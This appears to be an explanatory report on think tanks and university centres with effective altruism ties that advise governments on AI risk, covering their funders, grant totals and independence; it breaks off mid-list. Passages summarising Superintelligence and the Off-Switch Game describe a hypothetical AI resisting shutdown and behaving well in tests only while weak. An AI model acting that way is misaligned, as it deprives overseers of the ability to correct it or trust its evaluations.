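# Research organisations with effective altruism ties that advise governments on AI risk

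## Effective altruism, its funders and what counts as a tie

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. Reducing catastrophic risk is one of its main causes. Since the mid-2000s, donors and researchers connected with the movement have founded or funded university centres, think tanks and nonprofits that study catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or permanent collapse. Many of these organisations also advise international bodies and governments in the United States and Europe. Critics think this gives the movement too much say over AI policy. Defenders regard the work as ordinary policy research, funded by donors who took up the subject early. Much of the dispute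 depends on what people mean by "EA-aligned", which is hard to define without knowing the movement and its funders.

### How a charity movement took up AI

Accounts of effective altruism usually start with an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad. An October 2026 Agence France-Presse explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes what followed. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. Earlier charity ratings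 had looked at measures such as overhead and executive pay, but the new groups wanted to know what a donation achieved.

Effective altruism became linked to AI through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a leading moral priority. If future lives count as much as present ones, and there may be very many of them, then the loss from human extinction would far exceed the deaths of the people alive at the time. Even a small reduction in the probability of extinction could then do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. This argument applies to any event that could end humanity. The rationalists, a neighbouring online community, focused on AI. Their central writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

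The movement's method of choosing causes also favoured AI safety. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder linked to effective altruism, compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it attracts) and tractability (how much extra money would help). When it began funding AI safety in 2015, very few philanthropists were in the field, so the cause did well on neglectedness. It also argues that competition leads AI companies to underinvest in safety, because a more capable system rewards the company quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on other people.

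That last argument does not depend on longtermism. Neither does the worry that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, because most of the people at risk would then be alive today. Someone who works on catastrophic AI risk may therefore be a longtermist, or may simply think the danger is near.

### Why "aligned" is hard to define

Effective altruism has no leader, spokesperson or membership list. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), another Agence France-Presse report. The report quotes a conference-goer who called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Surveys give a rough picture of the people involved. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites one from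 2024 in which 70 percent leaned left, 68.8 percent were men and the average age was 32.4. But a survey of people who see themselves as part of the movement does not show whether a particular think tank researcher belongs to it.

The Giving What We Can pledge is perhaps the closest thing to a public list of effective altruists, but it is a poor test of who belongs to the movement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has signed it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, but he says he is not part of the movement. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither he nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as one. Even Cari Tuna,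 who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, which interviewed her.

"Aligned" with effective altruism can mean that people use its method, rank AI risk among the world's most serious problems, depend on the movement's donors for money, or go to its conferences. Critics have reason to choose the widest of these senses, while the organisations they criticise have reason to choose the narrowest. Organisations have probably had more reason to drop the label since September 2026, when Trump administration officials began attacking the movement by name.

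### The main funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook). It became an independent organisation in 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy and took its present name on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* lists "the effective altruism community" among the things that money supported. The new name reflects a wish to serve other donors too. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures.

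Its AI giving has grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The funder seems not to have expected this growth, since Berger had written in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

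If the forecast holds, the three years add up to over $1.5 billion. A lifetime total is harder to give because the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of grantmakers in the field, counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its compiler does not know how much the nonpublic ones total.

Not all of the $1 billion was for advising governments. Technical research accounted for $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. ResearchConnect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists governance and policy as one of the AI fund's strands, alongside technical safety and capacity building, but the yearly totals have no separate figure for it. It is also unclear from their wording whether the totals include all of the policy grants.

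AI has not displaced the older causes. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years, and Forbes India's account of the couple's giving is consistent with this. The gap at Coefficient Giving has narrowed considerably in 2026, although its global health funding has also increased by a large amount. The announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* quotes the funder's decision to raise its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, as a one-off surge. The $1 billion is about the size of the funder's whole AI safety portfolio.

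Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the other large individual donor. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, against a commitment of $42 million. He had set the commitment at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Part of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its evaluators, called recommenders, each draw a curve for every applicant that estimates how much good each additional dollar would do, then discuss the applicants and revise their curves. Tallinn sets his own curves for how far to defer to each recommender. A program then calculates the grants, and he can adjust the final amounts.

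Tallinn was the only funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which had twelve recommenders, three of whom chose to stay anonymous. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the total as $34.33 million, above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient also raises money elsewhere. The fund says these pledges are meant partly to make recipients more independent. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimates $10 million to $20 million for the largest of the 2026 tracks.

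Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, and it received early general support from Coefficient Giving, so the funders are not wholly separate. Its private Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers the fund's report on those payments to potential donors looking to give over $100,000, so outsiders can learn less about the payments than about the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists publicly. Longview also ran a smaller fund open to everyone, the Emerging Challenges Fund, for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022 when Longview decided in 2026 to close it and concentrate on major donors.

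The FTX Future Fund was a serious rival to all of these for a few months. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the movement's best-known donor, and gave to longtermist causes including AI safety. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. In 2024, a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

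The movement's reputation suffered badly, and its grantees learned how much they depended on a few wealthy donors, a dependence that continues. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of donations to AI companies' stock-market listings.

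### General-support and project grants

An organisation may spend a general-support grant as it chooses, while a project grant pays only for a stated piece of work. Nearly every award in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is general support, though at large institutions the money usually goes to a single unit. Coefficient Giving offers both kinds. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited bids for either, typically at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Project grants can be very narrow. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving recommended $30,000 towards a documentary film and $50,000 towards a conference.

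General support looks like the freer kind of money, and for the choice of topics it is. But if a single donor's general support covers most of a budget, a decision not to renew it threatens the whole organisation, whereas the end of a project grant may cost only the project. The type of grant therefore says rather little until one also knows its share of the budget. GiveWell (2017) treats the share as something to limit, and caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating expenses. (The cap applies to GiveWell's own running costs. The $1 billion for the charities it recommends is a separate matter.)

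### Four kinds of tie

In this report, a tie is a documented link to effective altruism through an organisation's founders, funding, staff or description of itself. A founder tie is permanent, even if the founders left years ago and their successors think differently. Funding can change every year, and a grant that keeps a small nonprofit running may be a tiny share of a large one's budget. Staff ties are easy to find but hard to interpret. Transformer, which discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, but attending a conference does not show what someone believes or how it affects their work. An organisation's description of itself is the easiest tie to check, but also the easiest to change if the label becomes awkward.

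An organisation can have some kinds of tie to effective altruism without others. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has a founder tie, since Tallinn helped to found and fund it, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The RAND Corporation, an American research institution that dates from the 1940s, has no founder tie, but its funding ties include $1.02 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 for its Technology and Security Policy Center. Anthropic shares the movement's concern about catastrophic risk and has many staff with links to it, but its chief executive rejects the effective altruist label.

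All three could defensibly be called "EA-aligned", but the label would be nearly useless. Tallinn helped found the Cambridge centre, but that does not establish that donors direct its research today. The grant to RAND is not evidence that its analysts are longtermists, and Amodei's denial does not show that the movement's ideas have no influence at his company.

### Two kinds of independence

Evidence of a tie does not establish how it affects the research. An organisation has independence in choice of questions if it can decide what to study regardless of what a funder wants, and independence of findings if it can reach and publish conclusions a funder would not welcome. It can have one without the other. For example, a funder might give a think tank a project grant to study whether governments should license large AI models. The funder has chosen the question, but the think tank's findings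 are still independent if it can conclude that licensing would do more harm than good and publish that. A centre that receives general support might choose all its own topics but shelve a draft that would embarrass its main donor.

The largest funder is fairly open about wanting a part in choosing which questions organisations work on. In his letter, Berger warns against slotting grantees into the funder's own vision, "almost like subcontractors", and he values backing any proposal above a set bar, because grantees often know their field better. But he also asks staff to take ownership of whole problems and to help create organisations that do not yet exist. Coefficient Giving followed in September with *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders to take on AI safety problems that, in its view, nobody owns. The funder has at least partly chosen the subject of any organisation that begins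 this way, however much freedom the organisation has afterwards.

Findings are harder to judge from outside, because funder and grantee may agree without any pressure. The funder may have chosen people who already agreed, which is called a selection effect. The conditions for this exist. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely substantially on rules of thumb. Such rules plausibly favour applicants whose reasoning a recommender already finds familiar. A researcher chosen this way could truthfully say that no donor had ever asked for a particular conclusion, and the funded work as a whole might still lean towards the donors' views.

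## Research centres at universities

Much of the early research on catastrophic AI risk took place at universities. A university can give a small group credibility and, in principle, protect its researchers from their donors, but it also controls whom they hire and which grants they accept. Five centres have mattered most in advising governments: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began there; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. All five have taken money from donors linked to effective altruism, though some have depended on that money far more than others.

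### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just made a very large gift to Oxford. Anders Sandberg joined soon afterwards and later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). The report puts the funding from Martin's school at Oxford at £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016.

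Some of these early funders influenced what FHI studied. The European Union paid for the institute's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared risk by relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. Sandberg thought the insurance research was useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it to another Oxford group. With only three salaried researchers besides the director, the institute sometimes took on less relevant work to cover its costs.

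AI became a major subject around 2010. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), FHI's best-known publication. The book relies on philosophical argument rather than experiments. Bostrom first claims that a system could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, the system would usually achieve more of it with extra resources and less if switched off, so even a harmless-sounding goal could give it a reason to resist control. It might also behave well in tests while it was too weak to get away with anything else, in which case good results would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was stronger. Bostrom concludes that researchers should work out how to control such systems before anyone builds one. His argument depends heavily on whether advanced AI will pursue goals as consistently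 as he assumes, which philosophical argument alone can't settle.

FHI's income rose sharply after the book. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together these grants were more than three times what the Martin school, Amlin and private donors had contributed up to 2016. Sandberg writes that unrestricted money from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission" let the staff expand in whatever way they thought most useful. This gave them more freedom to choose their research questions than they had in the insurance project. But as the word "aligned" suggests, the foundation was also choosing people who already shared its concerns.

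FHI's other ties to effective altruism are close, although Bostrom founded it before the movement had a name. Toby Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, was a senior researcher there. FHI ran a joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2021 moved into the same building. The influence probably went more from the institute to the movement than the other way, because longtermism owes a good deal to Bostrom's writing, as Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, points out. (The magazine that published Ough's article, Asterisk, discloses that it receives money from Coefficient Giving.)

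The Future of Humanity Institute had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Several of them gave evidence to the UK parliament, and Nick Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

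The university has explained very little. In a statement printed in the Oxford Times, it referred to a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

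In its closing notice, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation. Former staff told Ough they believed the faculty had meant the freezes to stifle their work.

Some of the harshest judgements of FHI come from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before moving to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, and said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

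FHI once asked its largest donor to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university did not take this well. It is one of the few documented cases of a funder linked to effective altruism pressing a university directly, and it seems to have failed.

Two scandals made the institute's position worse, but they did not start the dispute, since the freeze was already at least two years old when the first one broke. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 damaged FHI's reputation along with the movement's. Two months later, a 1996 email became public in which Bostrom had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He apologised, and the university suspended and investigated him. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and regarded his apology as sincere. According to Bostrom,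 the university also said the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him.

Nearly all the detail about the closure comes from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his questions with its existing statement. Hostility to the subject probably does not fully explain the closure. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough calls it "less zany" and easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship. Work on the subject also continued at Oxford, where Ord went on to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.

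### GovAI leaves Oxford

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, came to FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. GovAI gives 2018 as the year he founded the centre; accounts that say 2017 count the programme that preceded it. GovAI became FHI's largest team, then left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

Sandberg says the group moved to escape the philosophy faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more specific cause. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the centre's status as part of the university depended on his post there. The announcement mentions lower administrative costs only as background. It is probably the better guide to what triggered the move, although some of the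 people involved still worked at Oxford and had reason to be polite.

One benefit of Oxford's refusal was that it prevented an employee of an AI company from also running an Oxford centre that studied how to regulate AI companies. A reader of the announcement raised this conflict of interest, because Dafoe was going to stay on as co-leader. An organiser replied that they had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts, but that anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the decision. When GovAI relaunched that October, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become president, an advisory role. GovAI also published a conflict-of-interest policy. That was a reasonable answer, but an organisation can change its own policy much more easily than it can change a university's rules.

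The new nonprofit relied heavily on the movement. In its relaunch notice (GovAI), it thanked Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Centre for Emerging Risk Research for funding. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its temporary fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing funds on its behalf. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, sat on the advisory board with Ord and Dafoe. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI also used the movement's terms to describe itself, writing in the 2021 announcement of supporting "the longtermist AI governance community".

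GovAI's most influential paper is probably *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung, its head of policy, published in 2023 with colleagues from several institutions. They presented no new data, but argued that regulation is needed because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent a released model from doing harm, and models can spread quickly. The paper recommends safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Companies would assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model and keep monitoring it afterwards. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their knowledge of the systems made the proposals more practical, but their employers had an interest in the rules.

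GovAI's Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025. In June 2025 GovAI announced its move from Oxford to a new office in London. Senator Ted Cruz has written a letter criticising its contacts in Washington.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Tallinn founded the Cambridge centre (CSER) in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. FHI's administrator, Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director.

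CSER has had a wider mix of funders than FHI had in its last years. It secured a grant for 2019 to 2024 from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, with matching money from others. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thank the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation, an environmental foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They give no sums, so the share that came from the movement cannot be calculated. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants at just over $200,000 by June 2022. That is small for a centre of this size, although Tallinn may have given money by other routes.

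The largest grant with a published figure was $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, to pay for a director for five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), CSER could not have recruited a director without this support. Matthew Connelly took the post in July 2023 but left before the five years were up. The University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae* says S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, became director in March 2025, although a university news item still described her as new in May 2026.

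AI is only one of CSER's subjects. Its 24 publications in 2022 included papers on extreme climate change and very large volcanic eruptions. Its most important work for AI policy is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a joint report with FHI and other organisations, led by Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER. The report grew out of an expert workshop in Oxford. Participants considered AI capabilities that existed or seemed likely within about five years, and worked out how criminals or hostile states might use them in cyberattacks, physical attacks and propaganda. This method produces plausible scenarios but can't show how likely they are. The main recommendations were that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers take the possible misuse of their work seriously and borrow practices from computer security. They might, for example,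 sometimes delay or limit publication.

In 2022 CSER advised the British government, the European Union, the World Health Organization and the office of the UN Secretary-General, among others. It is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Nuclear risk has become more prominent in CSER's work under Amadae, who has written with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons. The main recent project that Cambridge has publicised is an open course on nuclear weapons, launched in May 2026, which is closer to public education than to advising governments.

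### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET opened in 2019 in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a founding grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) reported the same amount at the launch. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had previously run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

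Open Philanthropy later added $8 million, which Good Ventures describes as general support but says was particularly for work on security and AI. A third grant, of $42 million, followed in 2021. CSET said this grant would cover the centre's costs through 2025 and had brought its total funding to over $100 million. The three grants add up to $105 million.

CSET has an unusually strong funding tie to effective altruism. It also has a founder tie if one accepts POLITICO's description of Matheny as "a luminary in the effective altruist community" in its 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The investigation concluded that Open Philanthropy funded the centre "almost entirely". CSET's spokesperson called Open Philanthropy its largest donor and said the centre had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. The Hewlett Foundation,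 which has no particular connection with effective altruism, has also funded CSET. It gave $3 million in 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, according to its *Georgetown University*, and another $275,000 in October 2024. Together, these grants equal about 3 percent of Open Philanthropy's $105 million. POLITICO's description of CSET's funding was roughly fair for those years, but it does not establish whether the centre had the discretion it claimed.

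Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* calls CSET "EA-aligned" and accuses it of encouraging a hawkish policy on AI. Much of CSET's work resembles that of other security think tanks, and some of the dangers it studies are immediate. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and three colleagues tested whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model, could write disinformation. The six kinds of task included rewording a given message and writing posts to set social groups against each other. In a survey experiment about sanctions on China, opposition to the sanctions was about twice as high among people who had read five short GPT-3 messages against them as among people who had not. The researchers had picked the messages, so the result depended on human selection as well as GPT-3's writing. Because people could hardly tell the text from human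 writing, the report recommends going after the fake accounts that spread it. That recommendation has become more relevant as models have improved, though the measurements are now out of date.

In March 2025 CSET sent the White House recommendations for its AI Action Plan, including measures to train more AI workers and to stop illicit transfers of technology. Helen Toner, who had been on GovAI's advisory board, became interim executive director later that year. The $42 million was meant to last only through 2025, and it is not clear who pays for most of the centre's work in 2026.

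### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Berkeley centre in 2016. Open Philanthropy helped launch it with about $5.6 million over five years and renewed its support in 2021 with about $11.4 million. The centre's tie to effective altruism is mainly financial. Russell was an established academic long before the movement existed, though he knew its researchers early on and gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in 2013.

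The centre mostly publishes technical papers. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Russell, uses a mathematical game to address the problem from *Superintelligence* of a machine that resists being turned off. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether it acts. The robot is unsure of U, the action's value to the human. Acting immediately is worth the expected value E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows the action only when U is positive, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than either alternative.

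Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that U is 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10. Acting immediately is then worth 2, but letting the human decide is worth 6, because the human would block the action if U were −10. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain what U is, and it weakens if the human makes mistakes. In this example, acting alone becomes the better choice if the human decides wrongly more than 40 percent of the time. The paper recommends that designers build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, instead of giving them a fixed objective. Its proof applies to a very simple model, and how to give a large modern AI system the right kind of uncertainty remains an open question.

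Russell tends to advise governments as an individual. He was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments published in January 2025.

### What a university host changes

A tenured professor can publish something that annoys a donor and keep their job. Russell has that protection, but most researchers at FHI did not. Bostrom hired people for two or three years at a time, and Sandberg estimates that about 30 percent of them received an offer to stay on. He defends the practice because it let FHI take chances on unusual people whom Oxford would otherwise have found almost impossible to dismiss. But it also made a researcher's next contract depend on the director's opinion and the institute's funds, so working at Oxford did not by itself make it safe to disagree with a funder.

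Hiring rules can limit the selection effect. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work they could recognise as scholarship, which made it harder for FHI to recruit only like-minded people. But Sandberg says the preference for people with conventional careers at elite universities sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines outside philosophy.

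Slow administration also affected the research. Staff at FHI invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's forecasting of the first wave of COVID-19, had an offer of philanthropic money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. According to Ough, the university could not easily accept it, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen.

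A university centre's policy reports may reach officials without peer review, because journals and conferences check only the papers that researchers send them. Researchers outside universities can also use peer review. GovAI, for example, has published in *Science* and at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. University ethics boards examine research on human subjects, such as a survey that shows people disinformation, but they do not normally judge whether a policy recommendation follows from the evidence.

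GovAI gave something up by leaving Oxford. In its report for 2020, it had praised its growing links with the university's departments of politics and computer science, and managing the move then took up much of 2021. But it gained more freedom to advise. The organiser who answered questions about the move described GovAI's earlier policy work as cautious and said it had "seldom passed judgment" on whether there should be more regulation. Two years later, its head of policy was recommending registration and possibly licences for AI developers. Leaving Oxford may have made that easier, but governments had also become much more interested in AI rules after the release of ChatGPT, and researchers still at universities helped write the recommendations.

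## Think tanks and research nonprofits outside universities

Unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, a think tank can hire staff or accept a grant without asking a faculty board. It has no tenured professors, so its researchers usually depend on contracts or donations. Think tanks that advise governments on AI range from RAND, which was doing military research decades before effective altruism existed, to small institutes founded by people from the movement.

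### RAND

RAND is the hardest to classify because it is an established government contractor that has also received large gifts from effective altruism's main funder. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948 and runs four federally funded research centres that advise the US government.

Most of RAND's work has nothing to do with effective altruism. RAND (2025) lists research from that year on protecting Pacific air bases from Chinese missiles, rebuilding Gaza and reducing the federal debt. Ordinary clients also commission some of its AI research. For example, the US Army asked how to pair soldiers with AI-guided machines, and RAND advised it to start with simple tasks because trust would be the main difficulty.

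In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave RAND $16 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million in October. The money attracted attention partly because RAND had helped the White House draft that year's executive order on AI, which the Senate Commerce Committee later objected to in a letter.

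RAND received another $2.5 million in April 2024 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*), $6 million that August (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*), and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). With the two earlier gifts, these come to $27 million. That total excludes a further gift in July 2024 and $14 million that Open Philanthropy gave separately for biosecurity.

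These sums are small for an organisation of RAND's size. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports income of $469.7 million for the fiscal year to September 2025, after subtracting subcontracts and research that RAND began itself. US federal agencies supplied about 71 percent. Contributions came to $59.2 million, foundations supplied $32.2 million, and companies supplied less than 1 percent.

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* use a different basis and report total revenue of $510.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $555.7 million in fiscal 2025. The gifts of October 2023, April 2024 and August 2024 totaled $19 million, or 3.7 percent of fiscal 2024 revenue. Including the July gift would raise that share slightly. The May 2025 gift was less than 0.5 percent of fiscal 2025 revenue.

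The gifts are a much larger share of RAND's donations than of its total funding. The $19 million is equal to 58 percent of the $32.7 million in contributions that RAND recorded in fiscal 2024, though the comparison is rough because RAND may have recorded some of the money as grants or in a different year. RAND uses philanthropic money to study questions that its clients have not asked, or that are too new for them. So Open Philanthropy paid for very little of RAND's work as a whole, but possibly for a large part of the research that RAND could choose for itself.

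The movement's share of funding is probably even higher inside RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND says donors support much of the centre's research, but CAST does not publish a budget, so outsiders cannot calculate the share. In September 2025, according to its accounts, RAND held $18.6 million in unspent money that donors had restricted to the division that includes CAST, up from $8.6 million a year earlier.

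The division's page on RAND's website lists supporters including Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Tallinn, Longview and Founders Pledge, as well as donors with no obvious link to the movement, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. Tallinn's 2025 grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund was for one of the two centres from which CAST grew. The grant also appears on Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk, in the entry *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

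RAND's total contributions nearly tripled in fiscal 2025, to $96.7 million. At the end of that year, a single donor owed roughly $35 million, about 68 percent of all unpaid pledges to RAND. RAND does not name the donor, and its lists of funders do not give amounts.

### What Open Philanthropy's gifts paid for

Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were formally for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny, the founding director of CSET, used money from Open Philanthropy's AI programme for a technology policy training programme, a fund for research on emerging technology, RAND's graduate school and a new centre on China. He used money from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme for biosecurity.

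Each gift matched the programme that paid for it, which suggests that both sides knew roughly what the money was for. This doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy gave instructions. Good Ventures explains that Matheny's earlier work in government and at CSET had impressed the funder, so the funder may have chosen someone who would have spent the money this way even with complete freedom.

CAST's subjects also overlap heavily with the movement's. It studies the security of advanced AI systems, AI's need for computing power and electricity, the use of AI in biology, and policy for new technologies. It is also trying to build AI analysts that could do some of its research. Other projects are on detecting new pathogens and on "mirror life", a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger humans, animals and plants. Military planners and health officials could reasonably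 want research on most of these subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence of a donor's influence on any one of them.

Another centre in the same division studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Its director, Joel Predd, wrote *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) with his colleague Jim Mitre. They argue that governments should prepare for five possibilities:

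- AGI gives one country a decisive new weapon.
- AGI changes the balance of power more gradually, for example through economic growth.
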